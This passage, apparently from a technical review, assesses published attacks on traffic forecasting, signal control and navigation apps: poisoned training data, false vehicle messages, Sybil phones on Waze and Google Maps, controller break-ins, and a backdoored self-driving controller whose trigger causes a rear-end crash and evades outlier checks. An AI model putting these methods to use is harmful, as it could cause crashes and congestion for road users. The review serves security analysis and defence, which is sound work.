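They call the undefended system highly robust. That is a fair description of how it handles false data, but it overstates the system's resistance to false updates, since an attacker who controlled one device in 10,000 reduced accuracy on handwriting by 10 percentage points. Simple defences, such as limiting the size of any one update, helped a lot. With defences in place, attackers who controlled 1 percent of devices reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent in most settings.

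The study covers only attacks on general accuracy, not backdoors. For backdoors, the results of Souly and colleagues are a reason not to assume that a small share of altered data is harmless. The study also assumes that the service can keep out large numbers of fake devices. An attacker who could register a million false phones would not have to buy or break into real ones.

Controlling the same percentage of the data can cost an attacker very different amounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25, so buying 0.01 percent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. Control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M cost $60.

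A traffic model's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to local harm. Suppose a million phones supply data to train a model of road speeds, and an attacker controls 1,000 of them. The attacker's phones may have little effect if they are scattered across the country, but if they all report from the same few streets, they could supply most of the data for those streets while hardly changing the model's overall accuracy.

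### How many sensors do forecast attacks need?

Researchers studying attacks on traffic forecasts usually measure how much data an attacker can change by the number of sensors affected. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) tested a decision-time attack on recorded speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area and 207 in Los Angeles, changing the data from 10 percent of the sensors at a time.

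In the Bay Area, the average forecast error about tripled, from 1.98 to 6.13. The paper reports this as a 67.8 percent loss of performance, which understates the increase because it is calculated as a share of the error after the attack, not before. In Los Angeles, where forecasts were already much worse, the strongest attack raised the error by only a quarter, from 6.35 to 7.94.

The 10 percent budget is looser than it sounds. Liu and colleagues let the attacker choose a new set of sensors at each time step, so the attacker needs access to every sensor they might choose, not just the 32 or so they alter at once. Each reading could also change by up to half the full range of speeds, and changes that large may not be hard to spot, even if there are few of them. But choosing the sensors strategically added little, since the Bay Area error still reached 5.90 when the attack picked them at random.

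Knowledge of the model made more difference here than at the Cologne junction. An attacker with full knowledge roughly tripled the error, while one who planned the attack on a surrogate model raised it by a factor of 2.3. Training the model on attacked data cut the error under one attack on random sensors from 6.15 to 2.47, and raised the error on normal data only from 2.03 to 2.09.

*Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) also studies attacks on live inputs, using data from 207 detectors in Los Angeles and 179 roads in Hong Kong. The attacker tried to make the model predict slow traffic where there was none, and could lower a speed to zero or raise it by half. False data at one location mainly affected forecasts for that location and those one or two links away, so the attacker had to pick locations scattered across a city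 to disrupt the whole of it.

Zhu and colleagues gave the attacker a budget of points rather than a percentage of sensors. Altering a location used one point for each link it had in the model's network, and the attacker had 50 points in the main comparison. Locations in Los Angeles had 14 links on average, so 50 points would cover three or four typical detectors. In Hong Kong the average was two, so the same budget would cover 25 roads. The Hong Kong forecasts proved more vulnerable, which Zhu and colleagues suggested was because traffic there changes sharply during the day. A simpler explanation may be that the budget covered a much larger part of the network, about 14 percent of all links by this count, compared with 1.7 percent in Los Angeles.

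The attacker didn't know how the model worked inside, but did need to test false inputs on it. The search ran for up to 30,000 rounds with two trials in each. Running all 60,000 trials on a live forecast that updates every five minutes would take about 208 days. A real attacker would need a copy of the model or a service that returns forecasts quickly, and this may be harder to get than access to the sensors.

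Neither study altered stored training data, so they don't show how much of an archive an attacker would have to change to spoil next year's forecasts. Both measured forecast errors, not traffic delays.

### One detector, a supplier's feed or a crowd of phones

It makes more sense for a road agency to start from the access routes and ask what share of the data an attacker could change through each one. The figures below assume the same city with 400 detectors.

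| Access route | What the attacker needs | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| One loop detector | Access to its roadside cabinet | 0.25 percent of the detector data |
| A supplier's feed | One break-in, or an insider at the company | Up to all of the city's probe data |
| A crowd of phones | A phone or false identity for each false vehicle | Much of the data for a quiet road, very little of the city's |

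A budget of 10 percent of detectors doesn't match any of these routes well. Someone breaking into cabinets would have to visit 40 of them across the city, while someone who got into the server that collects the readings could change the data from all 400 detectors. The budget makes more sense as a guess about how much an attacker could alter without being noticed.

Zhu and colleagues argue plausibly that users' phones are much easier to hack than a navigation company's server, but hacking the server would let an attacker change far more data. Suppose a road carries 1,000 vehicles an hour and one in ten reports its position. The company then receives reports from about eight vehicles in five minutes, so eight false phones would supply half of the data for that road. If 100,000 vehicles were reporting across the city, the attacker would need 100,000 false phones to supply half of the data everywhere.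 Both estimates assume that the navigation service accepts every report.

The supplier's feed therefore looks like the most valuable target for an attacker who wants to affect a whole city, through either live or archived data. Few of the AI practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues said that outsiders could reach their training data, but an agency can't see into its supplier's systems and may not know whether outsiders can reach the data there.

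### Which language-model results apply to traffic?

An attacker can change some web data by buying expired web addresses for a few dollars or by leaving comments, but neither method works on an archive of readings from an agency's own detectors. Probe data is more like web data, because it comes from other people's devices. An agency could also make the mistake that allows the expired-address attack, if it checked a supplier's historical data once and later downloaded it again without checking that it was the same.

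The figure of 250 documents shouldn't be applied to traffic data. A document in that experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, or pieces of words, while a traffic record may hold only a time and a speed, and one detector produces more than 250 records in a day. More importantly, most attackers would want to spoil forecasts for ordinary evenings, and an archive already holds many genuine records of those. Five false evenings move the simple average by 4 vehicles in an archive of 250 evenings, but by only 0.4 in an archive of 2,500. An agency therefore gets some protection from this kind of attack just by keeping more years of data, provided the attacker can't alter those years too.

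An attacker might need to change only a small, fixed number of records to make a traffic model respond to a trigger, such as a sequence of speeds that a detector would almost never record. To activate the trigger, the attacker would have to make the detector report that sequence again after training, perhaps a year later. Anyone who still had that access could falsify the live readings directly, so the trigger would be useful only if it changed forecasts far beyond that detector.

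## How far can an attacker control the signals?

An attacker who falsifies a detector's readings changes the traffic data that the signal controller receives, but not how the controller sets the lights in response. Huang and colleagues call this an indirect attack. In a direct attack, the attacker breaks into the controller and can change how it sets the lights. They object to studies that let the attacker set the lights freely without explaining how this would be possible. One study they criticise assumed that an attacker could switch chosen signals to flashing red.

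False data can only make a controller do things that its settings already allow. An attacker who breaks into the controller can change those settings, although separate hardware still limits what the lamps can show. Both attacks happen at decision time, and none of the studies below altered training data.

### One false car at a connected junction

Chen and colleagues attacked I-SIG, the connected-vehicle system that Huang and colleagues later copied with a surrogate. In Chen's attack, a single car sends messages with a false position and speed, which pass the system's identity check because the car has a genuine digital certificate. The car doesn't need to be in traffic and could be parked at a nearby gas station.

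Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew I-SIG's algorithm, the signal's settings and the layout of the junction, and could receive the same broadcasts as the roadside unit. The federal programme behind I-SIG published its source code, so anyone could have read it, but Huang and colleagues' objection to these assumptions is fair for most commercial controllers. The attacker ran a copy of I-SIG on an ordinary laptop and had about four seconds to compare possible false messages before I-SIG made its next plan.

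I-SIG sorts approaching vehicles by planned movement and expected arrival time, up to 130 seconds ahead. It picks the plan with the least total delay among those that leave the fewest vehicles unserved. By default it plans two stages, one for each street, so each movement gets only one green in the plan. If a car reports a very late arrival time, I-SIG has to keep the green on until then or until the green reaches its maximum length.

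Suppose the real traffic on the main street would clear in 12 seconds, while 20 cars wait on the side street. A false car on the main street reports that it will arrive in 30 seconds. I-SIG holds the green for another 18 seconds, which adds $18 \times 20 = 360$ seconds to the total waiting time on the side street. If the plan included a second green for the main street, I-SIG could leave the late car until then. Even if that car waited 60 seconds, this would be much less than the 360 seconds added on the side street.

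I-SIG's developers told Chen and colleagues that they planned only two stages because planning three took the roadside computer more than three seconds. That was risky because a plan has to be ready within the minimum green time, usually 5 to 7 seconds. In normal traffic, the two-stage plan caused only 6.5 percent more delay than a five-stage one.

The attacker could also exploit the way I-SIG estimates queues. When fewer than 95 percent of vehicles are connected, I-SIG has to estimate where the others are. In each lane, it finds the stopped connected car farthest from the stop line, treats the queue as reaching back to that car, and allows 6.56 metres per vehicle. If that car is 20 metres back, the estimate is about 3 vehicles. If another car then falsely reports that it has stopped 150 metres back, the estimate rises to about 23. The attacker can therefore add about 20 nonexistent vehicles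 using one car and no Sybil identities.

### How much delay the false car caused

Chen and colleagues first tried every possible false message on 873 snapshots of simulated traffic. With two-stage planning and every vehicle connected, the most damaging message raised the estimated total delay in 99.9 percent of snapshots, by an average of 68 percent. With five-stage planning, the average increase was 11.5 percent.

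They then simulated a real intersection, using an hour of traffic they had filmed and counted. The attacker sent a false message before every new plan, and total delay rose as follows.

| Share of vehicles connected | Two-stage planning (default) | Five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

The largest increases came from false queues in the five-stage version. Real vehicles that missed one green light because of the attack could miss the next one too, and the left-turn queues grew until they blocked the through lanes. In one run, about 22 percent of the vehicles that arrived on the worst approach after the jam began took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

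Those jams didn't build up under the default settings. The seven-minute trips occurred in a version of I-SIG that its developers considered too slow for the roadside computers of the time. Under the default settings, delay still rose by about half or more.

Chen and colleagues recommend faster roadside computers, which would allow longer plans. By their figures, this would help only once nearly every vehicle is connected. Before then, planning five stages instead of two would roughly triple the delay that the attacker adds. They cite an estimate that connecting 95 percent of vehicles would take 25 to 30 years, even if the government required the equipment in all new cars.

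They also calculate that the attack could make traffic 23.4 percent worse than it would be without I-SIG. Earlier tests had found that I-SIG cut delay by 26.6 percent, leaving 73.4 percent of the original delay, and the attack then adds 68.1 percent to that:

$$0.734 \times 1.681 \approx 1.234$$

This is only a rough estimate, because it combines the benefit measured in one setting with the harm estimated in another.

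In Huang and colleagues' test, a single late-arriving car added only 19 percent, also against two-stage planning. The difference may be partly because the attacker had to plan with a surrogate. The junctions and traffic also differed, and the simulation limited green lights to 30 seconds, which restricted how long a late car could hold the light.

In all these simulations, the controller kept to its minimum and maximum green times. The attacker could cause a serious jam by influencing how I-SIG divided the time between movements, but couldn't directly command a particular light.

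### Thirty cars posing as three hundred

A group of drivers might attack signals to shorten their own trips. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) simulates this on a road network based on Monaco, with learned controllers running the signals at 30 junctions. Thirty of the 493 vehicles colluded, and each could report itself as anything from zero to ten vehicles. The attackers didn't know how the controllers worked.

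The colluding cars needed a lot of help from each other. Each knew how many vehicles, and how many fellow colluders, were approaching the next junction. They shared part of a neural network that interpreted the traffic, and exchanged messages so that two of them wouldn't compete for different greens. They learned what to report by trial and error in about 3,000 simulated runs. Qu and colleagues say that even 1,000 runs could take at least a year in real life.

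| What the 30 cars reported | Their average wait | Other vehicles' average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle each (the truth) | 15.3 s | 25.3 s |
| Ten vehicles each, always | 2.0 s | 37.6 s |
| A number learned through coordination | 1.2 s | 40.9 s |

Nearly all of the benefit came from exaggerating. The colluders cut their wait by 87 percent by always reporting ten vehicles, and the year of learning would have saved them less than one more second per trip. As at the Cologne junction, the attackers already knew in which direction to change the data. Drivers could get most of the benefit without the elaborate coordination, so including it makes the attack look less realistic than it is.

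The attackers would still need false identities. Qu and colleagues assume that a car might carry several valid certificates, and they recommend strict certification as the main defence. If the system allowed only one certificate per car, this attack would fail, but the attack by Chen and colleagues would still work because it uses the car's real identity. In the Monaco simulation, colluders also benefited when they used fewer false identities. When each car could pose as at most three vehicles, the colluders' waiting-time score improved by about 66 percent.

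Certificates may offer less protection if cars also report what their sensors detect around them. *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception* (Li, Zhu and Feng) describes a black-box attack on signals that use such reports. In a system like this, one certified car could presumably report several vehicles that don't exist.

### Inside a working signal network

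Researchers have carried out a direct attack on a real network, which is stronger evidence than these simulations provide. With a Michigan road agency's permission, Ghena and colleagues examined its system of just under 100 signals. They found unencrypted radio links, default passwords and controller software with known flaws. Anyone who got into the network at one point could send commands to every signal on it.

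Ghena and colleagues tested several attacks at one T-junction and changed the lights on command. MIT Technology Review's *Researchers Hack Into Michigan's Traffic Lights* (2014) describes this as hacking into nearly 100 traffic lights. They did enter a network of that size, but they changed the lights only at the one junction. The study also covers only one agency, although they expected similar weaknesses elsewhere. When they reported the flaws, the controller's manufacturer replied that it had followed the industry standard and that "it is that standard which does not include security".

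Without faking any traffic data, an intruder in this network could change the minimum and maximum length of each green light, or add rules that froze the lights or changed them early. The intruder also didn't need a model of how the controller would respond to false data, so the debate over white-box and black-box attackers is largely irrelevant here.

Huang and colleagues argued that direct attacks are less realistic because attackers would have to open the roadside cabinet or get into the traffic management centre, which people would easily notice. In the Michigan test, however, researchers reached a controller by radio from more than half a mile away. A better-secured network might well force an attacker to go to the cabinet, so whether the argument holds may depend on the city.

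### Warnings about controllers since 2014

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) responded to the Michigan findings in its *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014), which told state transport departments to replace default passwords, encrypt their wireless links and start keeping logs. FHWA also warned that these weaknesses left safety dependent on the malfunction management unit and the conflict monitor, the hardware that checks the controller's output.

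Later warnings show that the problem wasn't limited to one manufacturer or one type of radio. *Econolite EOS (Update A)* (2023), a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes flaws in controller software that could give a remote attacker "full control over traffic lights". CISA rated the worst flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. A newer version of the software fixed the flaws, and CISA knew of no public tools for exploiting them.

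In July 2024, the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE published a record of a critical flaw in another controller, the Intelight X-1L. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-38944* (2024), the flaw could let a remote attacker run their own code on the device. CyberMaterial's news report on the flaw, *Critical Traffic Light Vulnerability Exposed*, says an attacker could change the signal timing or put a junction into four-way flash. In February 2025, the security company Nozomi Networks reported a flaw in Q-Free's MaxTime controller software. Nozomi Networks' *Missing Authentication for Critical Function* (2025) says an attacker could disable the system that checks who is logging in. Q-Free had not yet announced a fix, so Nozomi Networks advised agencies to restrict network access to the devices.

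These warnings show that remote break-ins were possible on several products for at least a decade after the Michigan study, but not how many controllers an outsider could reach. A severity score describes how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do to the device, but a controller with that flaw may be unreachable behind a well-configured firewall.

"Full control" also needs some qualification, since it covers the controller's software but not the malfunction unit.

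### Vehicles that may change the lights

Some vehicles are allowed to change the signals. *Preemption by Emergency Vehicles*, from the Texas transport department's manual, describes preemption, in which a signal can give fire engines and other emergency vehicles right of way when it receives a request by wire, flashing light or radio. Agencies typically install it near fire stations and on routes that emergency vehicles often use.

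A forged preemption request would be false data, but it could have much more influence than a false car, because preemption is meant to override normal timing, while the controller weighs a car against the rest of the traffic. Even so, in Texas, a request from a railway crossing always takes priority over one from an emergency vehicle, and the malfunction unit still checks the resulting lights.

A request is easier to forge if the signal doesn't check who sent it. The City of Detroit's *Miovision Detroit EVP Pilot Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a planned pilot in which fire department vehicles send their requests through a cloud service, which authenticates them and passes them to the controllers at selected junctions. This should make it harder to send a forged request from a fake transmitter at the roadside. But the cloud service is connected to the signal network, so someone who broke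 into the service might be able to affect every junction in the pilot.

### What the hardware still prevents

Chen and colleagues write that hardware enforces the minimum and maximum green times, and Huang and colleagues write that the malfunction unit protects these limits. In the Michigan network, however, the limits were settings in the controller, and an intruder could shorten the greens without triggering the malfunction unit. An attacker who only sends false data therefore cannot push green times outside the limits, because the controller follows its own settings, but one who breaks in may be able to change those settings.

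| Result | False data | Break-in over the network | Access to the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly divided green time within the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Greens shorter or longer than the limits | No | Yes | Yes |
| All lights red, or a forced flashing mode | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conflicting greens | No | No, if the malfunction unit works | Yes, if someone removes the safety equipment |

The table is based on Ghena and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, and other equipment may differ. Ghena and colleagues didn't test attacks from inside the cabinet, but they note that someone there could remove the safety hardware and turn all the lights green. A remote intruder can't do this, because rewriting software doesn't change the safety hardware's wiring.

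Claiming that an attacker can add delay is therefore very different from claiming that they can create conflicting greens. Traffic studies mostly measure delay, and their results don't show whether an attacker could send two streams of cars into each other. Delay can still be dangerous, for example if red lights hold up an ambulance.

The limits on green time don't prevent severe delay either. Huang and colleagues' simulated junction had a minimum green of 5 seconds, a maximum of 30 and 4 seconds between greens. Suppose 300 vehicles an hour want to make one movement, one vehicle crosses every two seconds of green, and each cycle has four greens in turn. If every green lasts 20 seconds, the cycle takes 96 seconds and 375 vehicles an hour can make that movement, which is enough. If an attacker gets the movement cut to 5 seconds while the other three get 30, the cycle takes

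$$5 + 3 \times 30 + 4 \times 4 = 111 \text{ seconds}$$

and only about 81 vehicles an hour get through. The queue would then grow by about 220 vehicles an hour without the controller breaking any of its limits. Something similar happened to the left-turning traffic in Chen and colleagues' blocked junction, which got only the minimum green.

An intruder who only wants to cause disruption can also exploit the safety hardware by remotely tripping the malfunction unit, which leaves the junction flashing red, like a four-way stop, until a technician resets it on site. Ghena and colleagues warn that an attacker could disable signals faster than technicians could restore them. If each visit took 45 minutes including the drive, two technicians would need more than 37 hours to reset 100 signals. The assumption about flashing red that Huang and colleagues criticised is therefore realistic for an intruder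 inside a network like Michigan's, but not for someone who only sends false vehicle data.

Staff can take back control by hand. Ghena and colleagues suggest that the agency could disconnect the junctions from each other, which would stop new commands from spreading. Disconnecting them wouldn't undo changes the intruder had already made, because added rules stay in the controller until an operator removes them. Subtle changes to the timing could last much longer than a flashing light, since someone would first have to realise that the congestion wasn't normal.

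### Which signals can an attacker control?

There seems to be no public count of signals under connected-vehicle or learned control. Chen and colleagues reported that I-SIG had been tested in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, and was being deployed in Tampa. The older federal estimate that adaptive control ran less than 1 percent of US signals suggests that connected-vehicle and learned control were both very rare at the time. Qu and colleagues mention that Alibaba's City Brain was managing traffic in more than 20 Chinese cities by 2021, but they don't say that it used learned controllers like the ones they attacked.

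Networked signals are much more common than systems like I-SIG. Ghena and colleagues cite a 2003 survey in which 62 percent of US intersections shared information with other intersections. That figure is old and doesn't show how many of those networks an outsider could enter, but it suggests that far more signals could be attacked directly than with the kind of false messages used against I-SIG.

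How far the attacker can set the timing with false data depends on the type of controller:

- **Fixed-time:** not at all, because the signal doesn't use live data.
- **Actuated:** partly. A false call can bring up a green for an empty lane or extend it to the maximum, and an attacker who hides real cars from a detector might stop their lane from getting a green.
- **Connected-vehicle:** to a large extent in simulation, but within the permitted green times. Much depends on how far ahead the controller plans and whether it checks messages against other sensors.
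- **Learned:** also to a large extent in simulation, where false vehicles strongly affected which green came next. The attacker still had to choose from the combinations that the designers allowed.

An attacker doesn't always need access to the cabinet to feed false data to actuated signals. Some detectors under the road send their readings by radio, and a researcher at the security company IOActive (2014) reported flaws in them that could let an attacker lengthen or shorten green lights, depending on how the agency had set up the junction. Chen and colleagues suggest checking connected cars' reports against ordinary detectors at the stop line, which would work only if the attacker couldn't also falsify the detectors' readings.

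After a break-in, the type of controller matters much less. Even a fixed-time signal will follow a false timing plan if an intruder can load one.

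## Do drivers react as the attack requires?

A signal controller follows its rules even when its data is false, but a driver who sees a false jam on a phone can ignore it. The false queues at the Cologne junction didn't have to fool any drivers, because those on the other approaches waited at the red light. But a false jam on a navigation map does no harm unless drivers change their routes, and a backdoor triggered by a traffic pattern stays inactive until nearby cars reach the right speeds and gaps.

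A few drivers changing their routes usually won't cause a jam. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour use a road, and 30 percent of their drivers take directions from the affected app. If 60 percent of those drivers accept a detour, 180 vehicles an hour move to another street. If that street has room for 200 more, no queue forms. If 80 percent accept, 240 vehicles move, and the queue on the detour grows by 40 vehicles an hour. The attack's success can therefore depend on a fairly small difference in how many drivers follow the app.

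### Asking people about false traffic alerts

Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, studied an attacker who lies to drivers directly, for example by text message. No model or signal receives false data, so this is a decision-time attack on the drivers. The researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, showed them a false message, and asked them how likely they would be to act on it, from 0 to 10. The table gives the share who answered 6 or higher.

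| Message | People asked | Would follow it | Would forward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about an accident, advising another route | 3,301 | 89% | 55% |
| Road sign saying the road ahead is closed | 1,000 | 97% | Not reported |
| Text about a one-day sale at a large store | 1,000 | 50% | 47% |

These answers are stated intentions from people who did not have to take the detour. Someone who answers 6 out of 10 at home might well stay on the usual road when late for work. Waniek and colleagues acknowledge that people may overstate what they would do, so they simulated a range of follow-through rates instead of relying on the survey.

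The simulation covered one day in Chicago, with more than 5 million trips. The attacker falsely reported trouble on ten streets, counting each direction separately. Finding the most damaging ten is computationally intractable, so the attacker instead repeatedly picked the street that lay on the largest number of shortest paths through the city. This required only a street map and no knowledge of that day's traffic.

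When 25 percent of drivers avoided the ten streets, about 1,100 trips took at least an hour longer than usual. When 75 percent avoided them, the number rose to about 29,300, about 27 times as many but still less than 0.6 percent of all trips. If the attacker picked all ten streets in the central business district and 75 percent of drivers avoided them, the effects reached streets up to 2 kilometres away.

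At a follow-through rate of 50 percent, the attack slowed the trips of 9.3 percent of drivers but sped up those of 7.3 percent. Waniek and colleagues attribute the faster trips to Braess's paradox, in which closing a street can shorten some journeys. A simpler explanation for some of them may be that drivers who believed the message left more room for those who ignored it.

The follow-through rates in the simulation are harder to reach than they look because they are shares of all drivers in the city, while everyone in the survey had already seen the message. If a false text reached 10 percent of Chicago's drivers and 89 percent of those obeyed it, only about 9 percent of all drivers would change their plans. Forwarding would increase that share, but the share would have to nearly triple to reach even the 25 percent that produced 1,100 very long delays.

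The simulated drivers also took the shortest route by distance, not the fastest, and didn't change it when they met a queue. They all kept believing that the road was blocked throughout the 24-hour attack. Real drivers might spread out over more streets, or return to the road after hearing that it was clear. Either response would probably reduce the harm.

An attacker needs less cooperation to draw drivers towards one place. In the simulated sale, 10 percent of drivers passing within a kilometre of the store went to it, which brought about 20,000 vehicles there. Traffic near the store got much worse, but trips that stayed more than a kilometre away hardly changed. Fewer people said they would act on the sale message than on the accident message, but those who did would all head for the same few streets.

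Waniek and colleagues considered sending false alerts to real drivers and measuring the result, but saw ethical and safety problems in manipulating so many people without their knowledge.

### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

Attackers can also mislead drivers through a navigation app. *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) treats these apps as a form of crowdsensing, in which phones contribute data about their surroundings that a service turns into information for users. Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020) call attacks on such services "road traffic poisoning", though the false data affects the live map and not a training set.

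The best-known example is a demonstration by the artist Simon Weckert, made public in February 2020. Weckert pulled 99 phones along a street in a handcart, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam there. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* reports that every phone had its own SIM card and was running Maps navigation. The technology site at first warned that the demonstration might be fake. Google then told it that Maps treats many devices in one place as a sign of a jam, and that this rare case had taken advantage of that. Google added that Maps could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but could not yet recognise travel by wagon.

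The false jam disappeared from the map when a real car using Maps drove past. According to Android Authority, it appeared only while the cart was moving along an otherwise empty street. A false jam does the least harm on an empty street, because there is hardly any traffic to divert.

The cart of 99 phones changed the map, but nobody counted how many drivers took another route. Waniek and colleagues (2020) wrote in an earlier version of their study that the trick made Google Maps "reroute all its users accordingly", but the 2021 version doesn't include that line. Even if Maps offered every user a new route, some might have ignored it.

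If one passing car is enough to clear a false jam, the attacker needs nearly everyone to obey. Suppose ten Maps users approach the street, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of taking the detour. The chance that all ten do so is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

About two times in three, at least one of them would drive through and correct the map.

### False cars on Waze

Attackers can fake cars without a physical phone for each one. Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014), in *Exploiting Social Navigation*, ran copies of the navigation app Waze on a computer and gave them false positions. Fifteen of these Sybil identities made Waze show a traffic jam on a university campus in Haifa and change its recommended route from one that was 1.5 kilometres long and took 3 minutes to one that was 1.6 kilometres long and took 4.

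The researchers could see the new recommendation, but they didn't measure whether anybody followed it. People who drove to the campus every day might have known not to. False reports of obstacles didn't change Waze's routes. Ben Sinai and colleagues say that such reports have a strong mental effect on drivers, who may slow down or choose another road, but they didn't test this.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) ran larger tests on Waze in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*. A single slow virtual car could create a jam on the map if the road had no real Waze users. The researchers also ran 1,000 virtual cars from one server and kept a false jam on a Texas highway for an hour. They worked at night on remote roads and stopped if a real user came near, so the study provides no evidence about how drivers react to a false jam.

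It does show how Waze combined conflicting reports. Wang and colleagues sent groups of slow and fast virtual cars along the same road and worked out a formula that predicted the speed on the map:

$$S = \frac{S_{\text{maj}} \, N_{\text{maj}} + S_{\text{avg}} \, N_{\text{min}}}{N_{\text{maj}} + N_{\text{min}}}$$

$N_{\text{maj}}$ and $N_{\text{min}}$ are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, $S_{\text{maj}}$ is the speed of the larger group, and $S_{\text{avg}}$ is the average speed of all cars. The formula favours whichever group is larger.

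Under this formula, drivers who obey the app help to keep the false jam on the map. Suppose three false cars report 10 mph on a highway where real cars travel at 65. If so many users take the detour that only two real cars remain, the average speed is 32 mph and the formula gives

$$\frac{10 \times 3 + 32 \times 2}{5} = 18.8 \text{ mph}$$

This is well below the 40 mph at which Waze marked a highway as congested. If five real cars stay on the road, the result is about 57 mph and the jam disappears. Drivers who take the detour no longer send the data that would correct the map, so an attacker may need fewer false cars to maintain a jam than to start one.

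Drivers may also be more likely to follow a false detour from Waze than one suggested in a text message, because Waze switched routes automatically when it estimated that the detour would be faster. A driver would have to notice the change and refuse it. But a false jam didn't always cause a detour, since Waze kept the original route if every alternative was even slower.

False jams on Waze didn't appear on Google Maps in these tests, although false accidents and roadworks did. Waze users could remove a false event if two consecutive users reported that it wasn't there. All these results are about ten years old, and both services may handle such data differently now.

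### A traffic planner whose drivers always obey

Some studies avoid the question of compliance by leaving drivers' choices out of their models. Yu, Thorpe and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing*, asked where a city should place a limited number of sensors, such as surveillance drones, to check traffic reports that might be false. The attack occurs at decision time, when a central planner uses false traffic volumes to assign vehicles to routes through a model of Anaheim, California.

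The planner minimises the total cost of travel for everyone, and all vehicles take the routes it assigns. Assuming full compliance is a stronger assumption here than for a normal navigation app, because the best plan for the whole city may send some drivers on a slower route to benefit others. Those drivers would have good reason to ignore it.

The false data was also extreme. The cost of using a road in this model is

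$$b + w\left(\frac{f+y}{c}\right)^4$$

where $b$ is the cost on an empty road, $w$ is a weight, $f$ is the existing traffic, $y$ is the traffic the planner adds, and $c$ is the road's capacity. Yu and colleagues set the existing traffic to half of capacity and had the attacker add a false volume averaging 30 times capacity. A road with a capacity of 1,000 vehicles and 500 real ones would seem to carry 30,500. Before the planner adds any traffic, the term in brackets rises from 0.5 to 30.5. Its fourth power becomes nearly 14 million times larger. A simple check against the road's capacity would reject such a report.

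The false data changed the best routes in only seven of the 27 postal areas in the model, because most of the other areas weren't on any of the eight available routes. Checking five areas was enough to bring the cost of travel close to its minimum. These results may help a city decide where to put sensors, but they don't predict how much congestion an attacker could cause. If only 30 percent of drivers followed the planner, both the damage from false data and the benefit of the sensors would probably be much smaller.

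### A backdoor triggered by the car in front

*Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) describes the backdoored self-driving car mentioned in the first section. The backdoor is planted during training, and somebody later has to produce its trigger on the road.

The controller in this study was meant to prevent traffic waves, in which cars repeatedly slow down and speed up for no obvious reason. In the main experiment, 21 simulated vehicles drove around a single-lane ring 230 metres long. A learned controller drove one of them, using only that vehicle's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. Before the controller took over, waves formed and vehicles kept braking. About 50 seconds after it took over, all the vehicles were moving steadily at about 3.8 metres per second (14 km/h), roughly 5 metres apart.

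To plant the backdoor, Wang and colleagues collected 80,000 genuine examples of traffic situations and the controller's responses. They added 800 false examples, about 1 percent of the total, that paired plausible speeds and gaps with a harmful response. They then retrained the controller on the mixture.

They planted two kinds of backdoor. One was for insurance fraud, since many countries hold the driver behind responsible for a rear-end crash. Its trigger was centred on a situation in which the controlled car is travelling at 4.02 metres per second, 2.36 metres behind a car travelling at 1.99 metres per second. A normal controller would brake here, but the false examples taught the poisoned controller to accelerate.

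In the simulated attack, a malicious driver in front slowed to about 2.2 metres per second for one second. The controlled car was then travelling at 3.99 metres per second with a gap of 2.17 metres. It accelerated at 0.78 metres per second squared and hit the car ahead a second later. The numbers fit, because a car that starts 1.76 metres per second faster than the one ahead and accelerates at that rate closes

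$$1.76 \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.78 \times 1^2 = 2.15 \text{ metres}$$

in one second, almost exactly the gap. The clean controller braked at 2.98 metres per second squared in the same test. If the car ahead kept its speed, the clean controller would have needed only about half a metre to match it.

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack from 20 random starting arrangements of the traffic, and the car crashed every time. With only 20 runs, the attack's failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, and the runs differed only in how the traffic started. Without the trigger, the backdoored controller's average score for keeping traffic fast and smooth was 468.2, only 0.2 percent below the clean controller's 469.2.

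The other backdoor caused congestion. When the car ahead was about 13 metres away and slowed slightly, the controlled car braked hard instead of gently speeding up, then accelerated again five seconds later. Traffic waves returned within about half a minute, and some vehicles stopped completely.

The crash backdoor requires only the malicious driver and the controlled car, as long as no other vehicle gets between them. The congestion backdoor also requires the drivers behind to follow closely and brake too hard, so that a small disturbance grows as it moves back through the traffic.

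### Would the false examples stand out?

Wang and colleagues also checked whether a defender could find the 800 false examples in the training data. They first measured how unusual the trigger situations were, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \bar{x})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \bar{x})}$$

Here $x$ is the set of speeds and gaps in one example, $\bar{x}$ is the average of the genuine examples, and $\Sigma$ describes how the measurements vary, both individually and together. With a single measurement, $d$ is the number of standard deviations from the average. The distance was 15.48 for the centre of the congestion trigger and 8.8 for the centre of the crash trigger. Both are below the cut-off of 26.98, which 99 percent of genuine examples fell below, so neither trigger looked unusual enough to reject.

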